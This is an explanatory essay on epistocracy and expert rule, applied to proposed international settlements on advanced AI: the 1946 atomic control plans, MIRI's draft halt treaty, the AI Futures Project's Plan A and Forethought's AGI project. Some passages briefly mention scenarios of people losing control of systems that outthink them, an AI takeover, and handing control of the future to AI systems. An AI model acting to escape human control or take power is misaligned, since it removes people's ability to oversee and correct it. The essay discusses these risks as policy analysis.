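# Epistocracy and rule by experts as models for AI settlements led by safety concerns

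## What epistocracy is and how the argument for it runs

Epistocracy is a political system that gives more power, by law, to people considered to know more or to have better judgment. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), formed the word from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge, as a name for rule by the wise. A country is an epistocracy only if its rules allot votes, vetoes or offices according to knowledge. Well-informed people have more influence than others in every democracy, because they brief ministers and write newspapers, but the law doesn't grant them that influence for their knowledge.

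Technocracy is an older, related term for decision-making by technical specialists, either across government or in one delegated field. The usual example is a central bank that sets interest rates. Technocracy overlaps a good deal with epistocracy, but a technocrat usually claims only to know how to reach a goal that somebody else has chosen, such as low inflation. An epistocrat in the full sense also claims to know better which goals are worth having.

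Artificial intelligence raises the same issue on a larger scale. An AI settlement is a lasting arrangement that fixes who may build advanced AI, under what limits, and who decides how its power is used. A safety-led settlement mainly aims to prevent catastrophe, and experts in AI risk largely design or run it. Could the arguments for epistocracy justify such a settlement if the people it binds never agreed to it?

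"Never agreed" needs some care, because most people have never consented to the state they live under, as Estlund (2007) points out in *Democratic Authority*. John Locke's answer was that people consent by enjoying the state's benefits. Estlund objects that a person could then consent without noticing, when the purpose of requiring consent is to let the person decide. An AI settlement fails the test of individual consent, but so does income tax. Collective authorisation is a weaker and more useful test. In *Truth and Despotism*, the second chapter of the same book, Estlund uses "democracy" to mean that the people subject to laws actually authorise them together. An AI settlement is therefore imposed without consent when it binds people who have neither agreed individually nor authorised it collectively, whether by voting on it or through representatives they can remove. A worldwide settlement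 would almost certainly do this to some people. Even if every democracy ratified it, it would also bind people whose governments are not accountable to them.

### From Plato to Brennan

The idea is much older than the word. Its best-known statement is in the fifth book of Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates proposes that philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. In the sixth book, he argues that nobody would choose a blind guardian over one with keen sight, and that a ruler who does not know what justice really is resembles a painter with no model to look at. Besides knowledge, Plato requires that the philosophers match other people in experience and virtue.

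Another speaker, Adeimantus, objects that people who spend too long on philosophy mostly turn into cranks, and that even the best of them are useless to their cities. Socrates agrees, and explains why with the story of a ship. The shipmaster is bigger and stronger than anyone aboard but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm. None of them has learned to steer, yet they insist that it can't be taught and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can. They drug the shipmaster, drink the stores, and call whoever is best at persuading the shipmaster a great navigator. They call the true pilot useless, but it is their fault that he is. The comparison works well for skill, but it leaves out the choice of destination, about which passengers may disagree even if none of them is ignorant of the sea.

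Aristotle had a shrewder reply than Adeimantus. Estlund reconstructs it with a standardised test, on which the best candidate will do worse alone than when working with the next few best, even though adding them lowers the average. A wise elite may therefore be wiser than everyone outside it and still less wise than a larger group that includes it. Aristotle allowed one exception, for a person so far above the rest that consulting them would gain nothing. Estlund cautions that the value of wide discussion does not by itself justify giving everyone a vote, because the wise could listen to the discussion and then decide among themselves.

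In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that everyone with a stake in a matter should have a voice, but that it was "a totally different proposition" to say that everyone should have an equal one. He thought a wide suffrage risked a low standard of political intelligence and "class legislation", meaning laws that the most numerous class passes in its own favour. His remedy was to give the educated extra votes. Graduates and members of the liberal professions would qualify, and so might foremen, merchants and bankers who had done their work successfully for some time (he suggested three years). Wealth as such would not count, except as a temporary makeshift. Anyone, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination.

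Mill set limits that later discussions sometimes drop. The educated must never have so many votes that they outweigh everybody else, or they would practise class legislation themselves. The person with fewer votes must be able to understand the grounds for the difference and see their justice. And the scheme covers only joint concerns. In a matter that affects one person alone, that person may follow their own opinion, however foolish. (A halt on dangerous AI is about as joint a concern as one could find, so this last limit would not protect anybody from it.)

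The leading modern defender of epistocracy is the political philosopher Jason Brennan, whose *Against Democracy* appeared in 2016. His argument, as Kogelmann (2022) retells it in *Finding the Epistocrats*, starts from juries. Defendants have a right to a competent jury, so a conviction should not stand if the jury reached it out of ignorance, irrationality, mental incapacity, prejudice or bribery. Electorates also impose high-stakes decisions on people who cannot escape them, and Brennan thinks that electorates often have the same five faults. He concludes that people should have a right to a competent electorate. He is willing to consider taking votes away from the least competent, whereas Mill proposed giving extra votes to the most competent.

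### The institutional forms

Epistocracy can take several shapes, and they differ a great deal in how much power they move.

- Under restricted suffrage, only people who pass a test may vote. Brennan suggests borrowing questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, or using the US citizenship exam.
- Plural voting is Mill's scheme, in which everybody has at least one vote and some people have more.
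- An expert veto leaves universal suffrage in place but adds a council that can strike down laws. Brennan's council would be open to any citizen who passed a competency test. It could not make laws, issue regulations or appoint anyone. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a similar veto for the US Council of Economic Advisers over "uneconomical" legislation.
- Delegated expert bodies, such as central banks, take over one field of decision. Where expert institutions rule within a bounded field inside a wider political system, the arrangement is a limited epistocracy.

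Kogelmann also describes a stranger scheme, the "simulated oracle", in which people who pass a test cast their own votes and also vote on behalf of members of their demographic group who failed.

Most of this literature concerns voters, but an AI settlement would more plausibly rely on a delegated body. Suppose a treaty forbids everyone in the world to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until a commission created by the treaty rules that the ban may end. The commission's members are AI safety experts who have spent years studying how such systems could go wrong. No electorate chose them, and none can dismiss them.

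The commission makes no laws, and its only power resembles a veto, since nobody may build until it agrees. But it differs significantly from Brennan's council, whose veto removes a coercive law, because a worldwide prohibition stays in force if the commission refuses or doesn't respond.

### The argument in three steps

Estlund set out the argument for epistocracy in order to reject it, and most later writers have used his version. *Truth and Despotism* divides it into three "tenets". The first is that there are correct standards for judging political decisions that do not depend on the procedure used to make them. The second is that a relatively small number of people know these standards better than others do. The third is that their better knowledge justifies their having political authority over the rest.

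The claim about truth is modest and requires no theory of what moral facts are. Estlund needs only that if ending the halt next year would be wrong, then it is true that ending it next year would be wrong. For the commission, the claim is that some times for lifting the halt are better than others, however anybody votes. If the halt is lifted too early, people may lose control of systems that outthink them, and if it is lifted too late, they may go without cures or wealth that the systems would have brought. Someone could deny that any time is better or worse than another, but that view is hard to accept, because it implies that civil rights campaigners were confused when they believed, before any legislature agreed, that just laws were better than unjust ones.

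The claim about knowledge is only that some people judge better than others. They need not be infallible, and people need not agree on who they are. The claim is compatible with moral equality, since people can deserve equal respect and still differ in judgement because of upbringing or education. Estlund also assumes, for simplicity, that those who know better would act in at least as good faith as the typical citizen. Applied to the commission, the claim is that its members are better than most people at judging when the halt can safely end.

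"When can the halt end?" is partly a technical question (how likely is a disaster if building resumes now?) and partly a question of value (what chance of disaster is worth accepting, for what benefit, and to whom?). Estlund's tenets concern knowledge of what ought to be done, which covers both. A researcher might be the best judge of whether the chance of disaster is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, yet have no special insight into which of those odds humanity should accept. Estlund remarks that technical expertise is easier to grant than moral expertise, but would do less to show who should have authority. The commission's defenders must either claim both kinds of expertise for its members or explain why the technical kind is enough. Even then, members might share some other trait that distorts their judgement, which is the worry behind the demographic objection.

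The last step is that because the commission's members know better when the halt should end, they should decide and everyone else should comply. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) gives a short version of the argument in which only this step contains a "should". The other two premises are descriptive. They are that political questions have true answers and that a small elite knows them. The last step adds that if there are such answers, those who know them should rule. A person can accept both descriptive premises and reject this conditional without contradiction. Estlund does so, and calls the inference from "knows better" to "may rule" the expert/boss fallacy.

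An earlier version of the argument, in Estlund's *Making Truth Safe for Democracy* (1993), had one more premise, which was that enough of the people who lack this knowledge must be able to recognise those who have it, both to put them in power and to make that power legitimate. At the time, Estlund thought this premise was the weakest point of the argument. It would matter for the commission because somebody would have to choose its members, probably governments that are not themselves expert.

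"The experts should rule" also has two meanings, which Viehoff (2016) separates in *Authority and Expertise*. It may mean that people have a duty to obey experts because they are experts. Or it may mean that experts should fill an office whose authority comes from somewhere else, such as the need for one body to coordinate everybody's conduct. On the first reading, a group of brilliant researchers with no official standing could bind the world by announcing that the halt must go on. On the second, the treaty would have to supply the authority, and expertise would determine only whom to appoint. If the governments appointed the second-best candidates by mistake, those candidates would still hold the power. A defender of the commission who relies on the treaty still has to show why it binds people who had no part in it.

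### Advising, deciding and enforcing

An expert body can do three different things. The first is to advise, as the commission would if it published its estimate of the danger and let governments decide whether to act on it. Advice gives people reasons to think again but otherwise leaves their duties unchanged. The familiar comparison with medicine is slightly misleading. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, notes that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, and that the doctor's expertise accounts only for the quality of the advice.

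If the commission decides, its ruling settles the matter, and it claims authority, which is a right to issue directives that others have a duty to obey. Where there is authority, the ruling itself creates the duty, at least sometimes even when the ruling is mistaken. Viehoff distinguishes obeying authority from two similar cases. A company that refrains from building superintelligence because it thinks the project monstrous is not obeying the commission, since it would refrain anyway. Nor is a company that refrains because it fears the inspectors, since it is only avoiding a penalty.

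Enforcing is a further step, and it involves coercion, which restricts what people can do by force or threat. Inspectors who cut the power to an illegal data centre coerce its owners. Whether they may do so is separate from whether the owners had a duty to obey, and coercion may be permissible without such a duty. For example, someone may stop a drunk from driving off in a lorry without claiming any general right to give the drunk orders.

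A body's title is a poor guide to which of these it is doing. If the treaty lets the halt end only when an "advisory panel" certifies that ending it is safe, the panel decides whether the halt ends.

Estlund's acceptability requirement is that political power be justifiable on grounds that no qualified point of view rejects. "Qualified" means roughly "reasonable". A mistaken point of view can still be qualified, but a crazy or vicious one is not, so the objections of someone who simply wants to dominate other people carry no weight. The requirement is met if there is no qualified objection to the justification, whether or not anyone has voted or actually consented. Estlund applies it in full to coercion and in a weaker form to authority.

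## What AI safety plans would let experts decide

People who worry about AI have written detailed plans, one of them a full draft treaty, but no government has proposed anything quite like a commission that would decide when the world may build superintelligence. The closest historical model is a body that the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. How much each plan lets experts decide depends largely on how much the strongest governments would insist on deciding themselves.

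### The atomic plans of 1946

In the winter after Hiroshima, the US government wanted a plan to stop any country, eventually including the United States, from having atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity), led its panel of five consultants. The other four were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March 1946.

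The consultants decided that a ban on bombs, policed by inspectors, would fail. Plants that prepare fuel for power stations do much the same work as plants that prepare material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do later. Policing is also dull work, so good scientists would avoid it, and the inspectors would soon know less than the people they inspected.

So the consultants proposed giving the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium ore, run the plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium, and do its own research on explosives so that nobody could surprise it. Countries could keep the safer work, such as using isotopes in medicine. Cheating would then be easy to recognise, because any country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

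This would have been a very large but limited epistocracy. Governments would agree by treaty that the authority's purpose was to prevent atomic weapons and spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Within that purpose, its managers would make decisions that governments and companies make in other industries, such as which lines of research to pursue. They would also have a large say in where "dangerous" work began, a boundary that would inevitably shift with new discoveries. The consultants said much less about who would supervise the managers. They proposed no punishments and relied instead on warning time. The authority would spread its plants over many countries, and a government that seized the ones on its own territory would alert all the others before it had any bombs.

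Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman appointed to present the plan to the United Nations, thought it needed stronger enforcement. His version, presented in June 1946, kept the authority and called for staff of proven competence. It added swift punishment for violators and removed the veto that permanent members of the Security Council could have used to block that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs before controls were in place, and that the veto stay as it was.

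At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued without result until 1949, the year the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb.

Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and historians disagree about whether any terms would have satisfied him. But the Soviets objected that foreigners would manage Soviet mines and plants, that a majority friendly to Washington would probably oversee them, and that the Americans would keep their monopoly in the meantime. These objections had little to do with the competence of the authority's engineers. In Estlund's terms, the dispute was about authority, so better-informed managers would not have settled it.

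### A halt run by two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position from Baruch on the veto in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Their paper contains a draft treaty with commentary. An Executive Council governs the agreement, starting with the United States and China as members, and may admit others. All members must agree before the Council takes any new step, and any member can veto a decision of the treaty's expert arm, the Coalition Technical Body.

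A country that suspects a secret data centre can ask for a "challenge inspection", but this also needs the agreement of the whole Council. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft allows to keep watching. Scher and colleagues justify the arrangement by the balance of power in AI, since no agreement would work without both countries.

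The draft's central limits are on the amount of computing used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations that a chip performs. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only techniques on the technical body's approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors from either country can refuse. Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking. A separate limit of 10²³ covers further training of existing models, because many of those are public and nobody can recall them.

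These thresholds are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, to train its V3 model. The thresholds work together with a rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

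Someone has to keep adjusting the computing limits. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, an unchanged limit would in effect be nine times looser after two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that the thresholds are guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

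The experts do have power here. The technical body proposes new thresholds, and its Director-General can impose them immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but they lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The technical body can also pause a training run that shows worrying signs, exempt uses such as medical technology from the limits, and choose the AI research that countries must ban. This last power would affect many people who have nothing to do with large data centres, because the ban extends to teaching and publishing.

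The Council can overrule all of this. It appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss that person early, whereas no one could dismiss the members of the imaginary commission. The draft is a little inconsistent about ordinary changes. Under one article they seem to be proposals that need approval, and under another they seem to be decisions that stand unless somebody vetoes them. If the two governments were barely communicating, their silence would block every change under the first reading and let every change through under the second.

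The treaty has no end date, and lifting the halt would apparently take an amendment. Amendments need only the agreement of the Council's members. Other countries can recommend one, but the Council need not adopt it. So the United States and China could end the halt together over everyone else's objections, and either could prolong it by refusing to agree. The halt could also end in practice before anyone formally decided to end it, if the technical body raised the limit tenfold, did so again a few years later, and neither government objected either time.

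Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. These include a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus, presumably among experts, that the methods would work on superintelligence. If the treaty required this consensus, alignment researchers would have something close to the commission's power, because a minority could keep the halt in force by remaining unconvinced. But Scher and colleagues only suggest the condition, and they leave world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of a longer or shorter pause, so the question of value stays with politicians, at least formally.

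The technical body's figures matter most in the draft's rules on the use of force. The draft defines developing AI beyond the limits without the body's authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. Given credible evidence of this, any member state may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort and must be proportionate, but they don't need the Council's prior permission. Countries that never joined can be targeted just as members can. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it remains a possible target afterwards.

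People in a country outside the agreement would not have authorised it, individually or collectively. The draft's legal argument for acting against them is self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That argument could justify coercion even if those people had no duty to obey the technical body. It depends on the danger being real, and so on the experts' judgement of where danger begins.

Under the agreement, the public has influence only through its own government, and in China that influence is slight. The political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises plans of this kind for leaving the public out. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. If the race would end that way, this is a strong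 reason for a halt but a weaker one for a Council of two. The draft is a bargain between two governments, with an expert agency to work out and update the details.

### Slowing down without a voting rule

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is a story about the future rather than a treaty. The same group of forecasters produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A describes what the group thinks should happen instead. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

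Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at its most basic, an arms control deal, which is a fair summary. Under the plan, the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. AI companies publish their research, and governments can see how everyone uses large stocks of chips. Either country can destroy the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own as a result.

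In one episode of the scenario, political leaders settle a dispute between regulators. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills on the job. The economic value could be huge, but safety tests done before a model's release would mean little if the model kept learning afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after threats and some shouting they agree that both countries will ban it. The regulators then work out the details.

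The experts in this episode give the warning, argue in public and draft the rules. They also disagree, at least partly along national lines, and the two leaders settle the matter. The scenario's general rule is that nations drop a training practice when a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. Plan A is therefore even more plainly a bargain between governments than MIRI's draft, which has a constitution.

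*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects mainly to this lack of procedure. Countries usually sign agreements to replace raw bargaining with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is supposed to do. Under Plan A, they would make their economies vulnerable to each other without knowing how they would settle a dispute. The critic suspects that no procedure would suit both sides. A vote between two members has no tiebreaker, and neither would want to let other countries outvote it, which was also the Soviet position in 1946.

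A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to let nations "muddle through" case by case, but argued that transparency and mutual deterrence would still be a significant improvement on the present race. That may well be true, but it does not answer the critic's worry about whether governments would sign. A government can prefer the plan's outcome to a race and still refuse to give its rival a switch that could wreck its economy.

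The critic also objects to relying on experts to raise the alarm. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. With AI, the alarm might be a consensus among a panel of experts, "notorious for disagreeing among themselves", that something dangerous was probably under way. A government could not easily tell a sincere alarm from a convenient one. So even a panel with no formal powers could matter a great deal if governments usually used its opinion as their excuse for destroying a rival's data centres.

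In the scenario, governments nearly halt AI progress in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts at almost all tasks. An expert body could in principle certify when it was safe to resume. But if nations improvise case by case, the decision to resume would presumably come from the same bargaining that produced the ban on continual learning, with experts advising each side.

Open research would let the public see more of how companies train their systems than it can now, and more companies in more countries would have advanced AI. In return, governments would be able to read much of what people do with it. By the critic's account, Plan A allows the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for services that guarantee that nobody stores consumers' data, another 100 million for services with a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion for services with none. If people used all of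 that capacity, only about a millionth of it would carry the full guarantee. The author who replied was willing to raise the private share considerably and thought the plan would still work.

In the same reply, the author conceded that some earlier proposals from AI safety people concentrated power to prevent an AI takeover, but said the group had worked hard to avoid this. Another participant doubted that good intentions would be enough, because the governments that carry out any such plan can agree to drop the parts that protect everyone else, and would usually benefit from doing so.

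Some of what the plan settles has little to do with safety. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy still roughly doubles every year under the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. An expert in AI risk might be able to say whether that pace is safe, but whether people want to live through it is a separate question.

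The last decision is the least settled. Around 2040, people in the *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario hand much of the control of the future to AI systems they have come to trust. In a comment on the plan, one of its authors agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough for this may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The hope is that many people will make progress on the problem during the years when they have access to AI of roughly human ability. This spreads the work widely, but it leaves open who would decide when it is finished.

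### Votes in proportion to shares

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that one coalition should win the race to build advanced AI. MIRI would stop that race, and the AI Futures Project would slow it down. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Under the proposal, a group of mostly democratic countries would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eventually superintelligence. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside it.

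The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up a worldwide satellite network in the 1960s. Votes would be allocated according to shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, which mainly means those that do not train large models without permission. Further members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

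Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, including which company does the work, when to release a model, and what limits to place on the document that sets out the AI's values. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67%, just over two-thirds.

But the shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count left those shares out, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could pass even major decisions by itself. Forethought's main proposal guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty at the end of the note omits that condition. Depending on which version governments adopted and how they counted, the other founders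 would have either a real check on American power or almost none. (They would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, as a physical check.)

The organisation may change the 10²⁷ threshold, and doing so is not on the list of major decisions. A simple majority therefore seems to be enough, so the United States could again decide alone.

The treaty gives experts very little formal power. If members cannot tell whether AGI has arrived, a committee of experts decides. That decision can affect how long the treaty lasts, because it is interim and permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the committee found that AGI had arrived in 2032, the deadline would move from 2045 to 2037, and some members would have strong reasons to want an earlier or later finding.

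Forethought acknowledges that its choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, and a promise that the project's members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all trade related to AI. The plan is also a bargain between governments, on terms that favour the country with the most to offer, and it is further from rule by experts than either of the other two AI plans.

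### Who would hold which power

Forethought's threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's ban because the two organisations have different aims, not because they disagree about how chips work. MIRI wants to keep everyone well away from superintelligence, while Forethought wants to keep competitors behind a project that will build it. The right limit in FLOP depends on its purpose, and choosing that purpose is a value judgement. A technical body that can change the limit will therefore make some of that judgement, even if its founders meant to give it only the technical part.

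Of these bodies, only the atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have come close to ruling its field, and only it would have done the dangerous work itself. The last row of the table below covers the 1946 plans, which concern atomic energy instead of AI.

| Power | Atomic plans of 1946 | MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues | Plan A, by the AI Futures Project | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
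| Advising | The authority's own scientists | The technical body | Regulators, independent assessors and anyone who reads the open research | An expert committee, only on whether AGI has arrived |
| Setting thresholds | Largely the authority, which would help redraw the line between safe and dangerous work | The technical body proposes and can act alone for 30 days; the US or China can block it | Governments, by bargaining; regulators fill in the details | Apparently a simple majority of votes, so the US alone |
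| Vetoing | Under Baruch's version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator | The US and China, each over every Council decision | No formal veto, but each of the two powers can threaten the other's computing | The US over everything; in the main proposal, any four founders over major decisions |
| Ending a halt | No halt, since the authority would do the dangerous work itself | The US and China together, apparently by amendment | Presumably governments, by the same bargaining | No general halt; members control the pace of the project |
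| Fixing what AI is for | Governments, by treaty | Left to world leaders, after the halt | Largely open, including who approves the handover to AI | Members, by a two-thirds vote |

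## The case for letting experts decide

In all three AI plans, governments still make the final decisions, and democratic governments answer to voters. Defenders of epistocracy see this dependence on voters as the weak point, because most voters know very little about what they are deciding.

### What voters know

Jason Brennan made the case in the Los Angeles Times (2016). Political scientists have tested voters' knowledge for 60 years, and in hundreds of surveys the typical American voter does not know basic facts, such as the unemployment rate or whether it is rising. Cardiff University's *Not so Ignorant After All*, a reply to sceptics about voters, repeats some of the figures that Brennan and the law professor Ilya Somin rely on. Forty per cent of Americans cannot name the countries the United States fought in the Second World War. At the height of the cold war, only a minority knew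 that the Soviet Union did not belong to NATO. Somin counts more than a third of the people who vote as "know-nothings". In Britain, voters on both sides of the Brexit referendum knew little about the European Union, and on some questions they did worse than chance.

Brennan attributes voters' ignorance to incentives rather than stupidity. One vote almost never changes an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying. Economists call this rational ignorance. Many people would work to pass an introductory economics course for $10 million, but few would do it for a one in 100 million chance of that prize, which is worth ten cents on average. Discussion doesn't reliably help either. According to a review of *Against Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brennan cites evidence that deliberation often makes people more biased and sharpens their conflicts.

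A large electorate could still decide well if its mistakes were random. The economist Bryan Caplan sets out this argument, known as the "miracle of aggregation", in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* before attacking it. Suppose 99% of voters choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, and the other 1% are well informed. The coin-tossers give each candidate about 49.5% of the total vote, so the informed 1% decide the election. The argument fails if the mistakes lean in one direction.

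Caplan's evidence that they do comes from a survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions about the economy. The two groups disagreed sharply and predictably. Caplan argues that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, confuses prosperity with employment, and thinks the economy is in worse shape than it is.

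Neither the economists' comfortable circumstances nor their politics seems to explain much of their disagreement with the public. The survey recorded income, job security, race, gender, party and ideology, so Caplan could estimate what an otherwise average person would believe after taking a doctorate in economics. The fact that economists are unusually well paid, secure, white and male explained less than 20% of the gap. Critics accuse economists of being right-wing, but those surveyed leaned mildly to the left, so adjusting for ideology slightly widened the gap. Caplan admits that this doesn't show the economists were right. For that he relies on the arguments in economics textbooks and on the fact that educated people in general answer more as economists do.

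The evidence of voter ignorance is strong, but Brennan, Caplan and Somin do not use it to defend rule by a panel of experts. Caplan wants to leave more decisions to markets. Somin, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also wants less government, and would shift many of its functions to states and towns so that people can "vote with their feet" by moving. Neither remedy helps with a worldwide halt on superintelligence, because the halt would deliberately restrict the market and would apply everywhere people could move.

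Brennan wants to give more power to people who know more, but he would spread it among a great many of them because concentrated power invites abuse. One of his schemes would choose 10,000 citizens by lot just before an election and let only them vote, once they had completed some training. He warns against confusing epistocracy with technocracy, which he describes as small panels of expert bureaucrats practising "massive paternalistic social engineering". The imaginary AI commission looks a good deal like the technocracy he describes.

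The surveys also compare the wrong groups for this purpose, because the alternative to the commission is a set of governments with scientific advisers. Nobody proposes to settle the details of an AI treaty by referendum, and Brennan himself says that parties and officials have significant independence from voters. Quizzes of voters don't measure how much better the commission would judge than a well-advised cabinet. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) accepts much of Brennan's criticism of democracy, but concludes that people may not know enough to make an epistocracy work well.

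### Expert rule in a single field

The philosopher Anne Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends something much closer to the commission. She would let "specialized institutions" rule in their own fields, such as public health or climate science. A specialized institution has the best available knowledge of a subject that is not mainly political. Ordinary citizens could not work this knowledge out themselves even with the time and the data, so they have good reason to believe what the institution tells them. The state also enforces its directives.

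On Jeffrey's account, epistocratic institutions have a right to rule because of what they know, and elected officials who approve of them are recognising a right the institutions already have. An agency that only advises a parliament therefore does not count as epistocratic, and strictly speaking neither does one that gets its power from a parliament.

Jeffrey's clearest example is a reform of FEMA, the American disaster agency. The president appoints its head, and it cannot use its powers until the president or a state governor declares an emergency. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, critics blamed an inexperienced director and local politicians who were slow to make the declaration. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that a finding by the forecasters would automatically activate the agency's powers. She would also have the relevant professions,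 instead of the president, assess who is qualified to be director. In an AI version, the commission's finding that a model was dangerous would automatically stop the training run.

Jeffrey also thinks that at least one such institution may already exist. In her view, the World Trade Organization's ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products was binding because the WTO was the expert body. This is hard to accept, because the WTO's members signed a treaty giving it the power to settle their disputes. Its expertise explains at most why they chose it.

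She worries most about the objection that expert rule shuts citizens out. If people ought both to believe an institution about the facts and to obey it, they seem to have nothing left to contribute. She compares them to students whose laboratory head tells them that their experiment will fail and orders them to drop it. The students could prove the head wrong only by running the forbidden experiment. A company that thought the commission too cautious would be in much the same position, since the most convincing way to prove a system safe might be to build it.

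Jeffrey replies in part that technical expertise doesn't settle questions of value, so someone can believe everything climate scientists say about flying and still think poverty is more urgent. But she adds that people who reject the values behind an order often disobey it. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, some Liberians kept to traditional healers and burials despite official measures, and researchers later identified this as a major obstacle to stopping the disease. Jeffrey admits that poor compliance would significantly weaken her case, because the main advantage of expert rule is supposed to be that it works.

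She therefore proposes that directives should let people with different values comply in different ways. Each person must have an option they can take willingly without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. "Evacuate or pay a fine" fails this test for a family whose religion requires it to stay and who cannot afford the fine. A limit on each person's carbon emissions might pass, since people could choose what to cut or suggest offsets the institution had not thought of.

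This approach suits carbon because a tonne saved in one way is as good as a tonne saved in another. It suits a halt on superintelligence less well. One violation might be enough for a disaster, so none of the options could include building it. The commission could let a laboratory choose between closing, training smaller models and moving to a monitored site. But it could offer no such choice to a patient who wants the halt to end because AI might find a cure in time. Jeffrey's proposal would make expert rule easier to live under, but it gives people little influence over the most important decision, which is whether to have a halt at all.

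### Arguments from emergency

Some defenders of strong measures argue from the danger of a technology rather than the ignorance of voters. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass, a ban on glass would have saved few cities.

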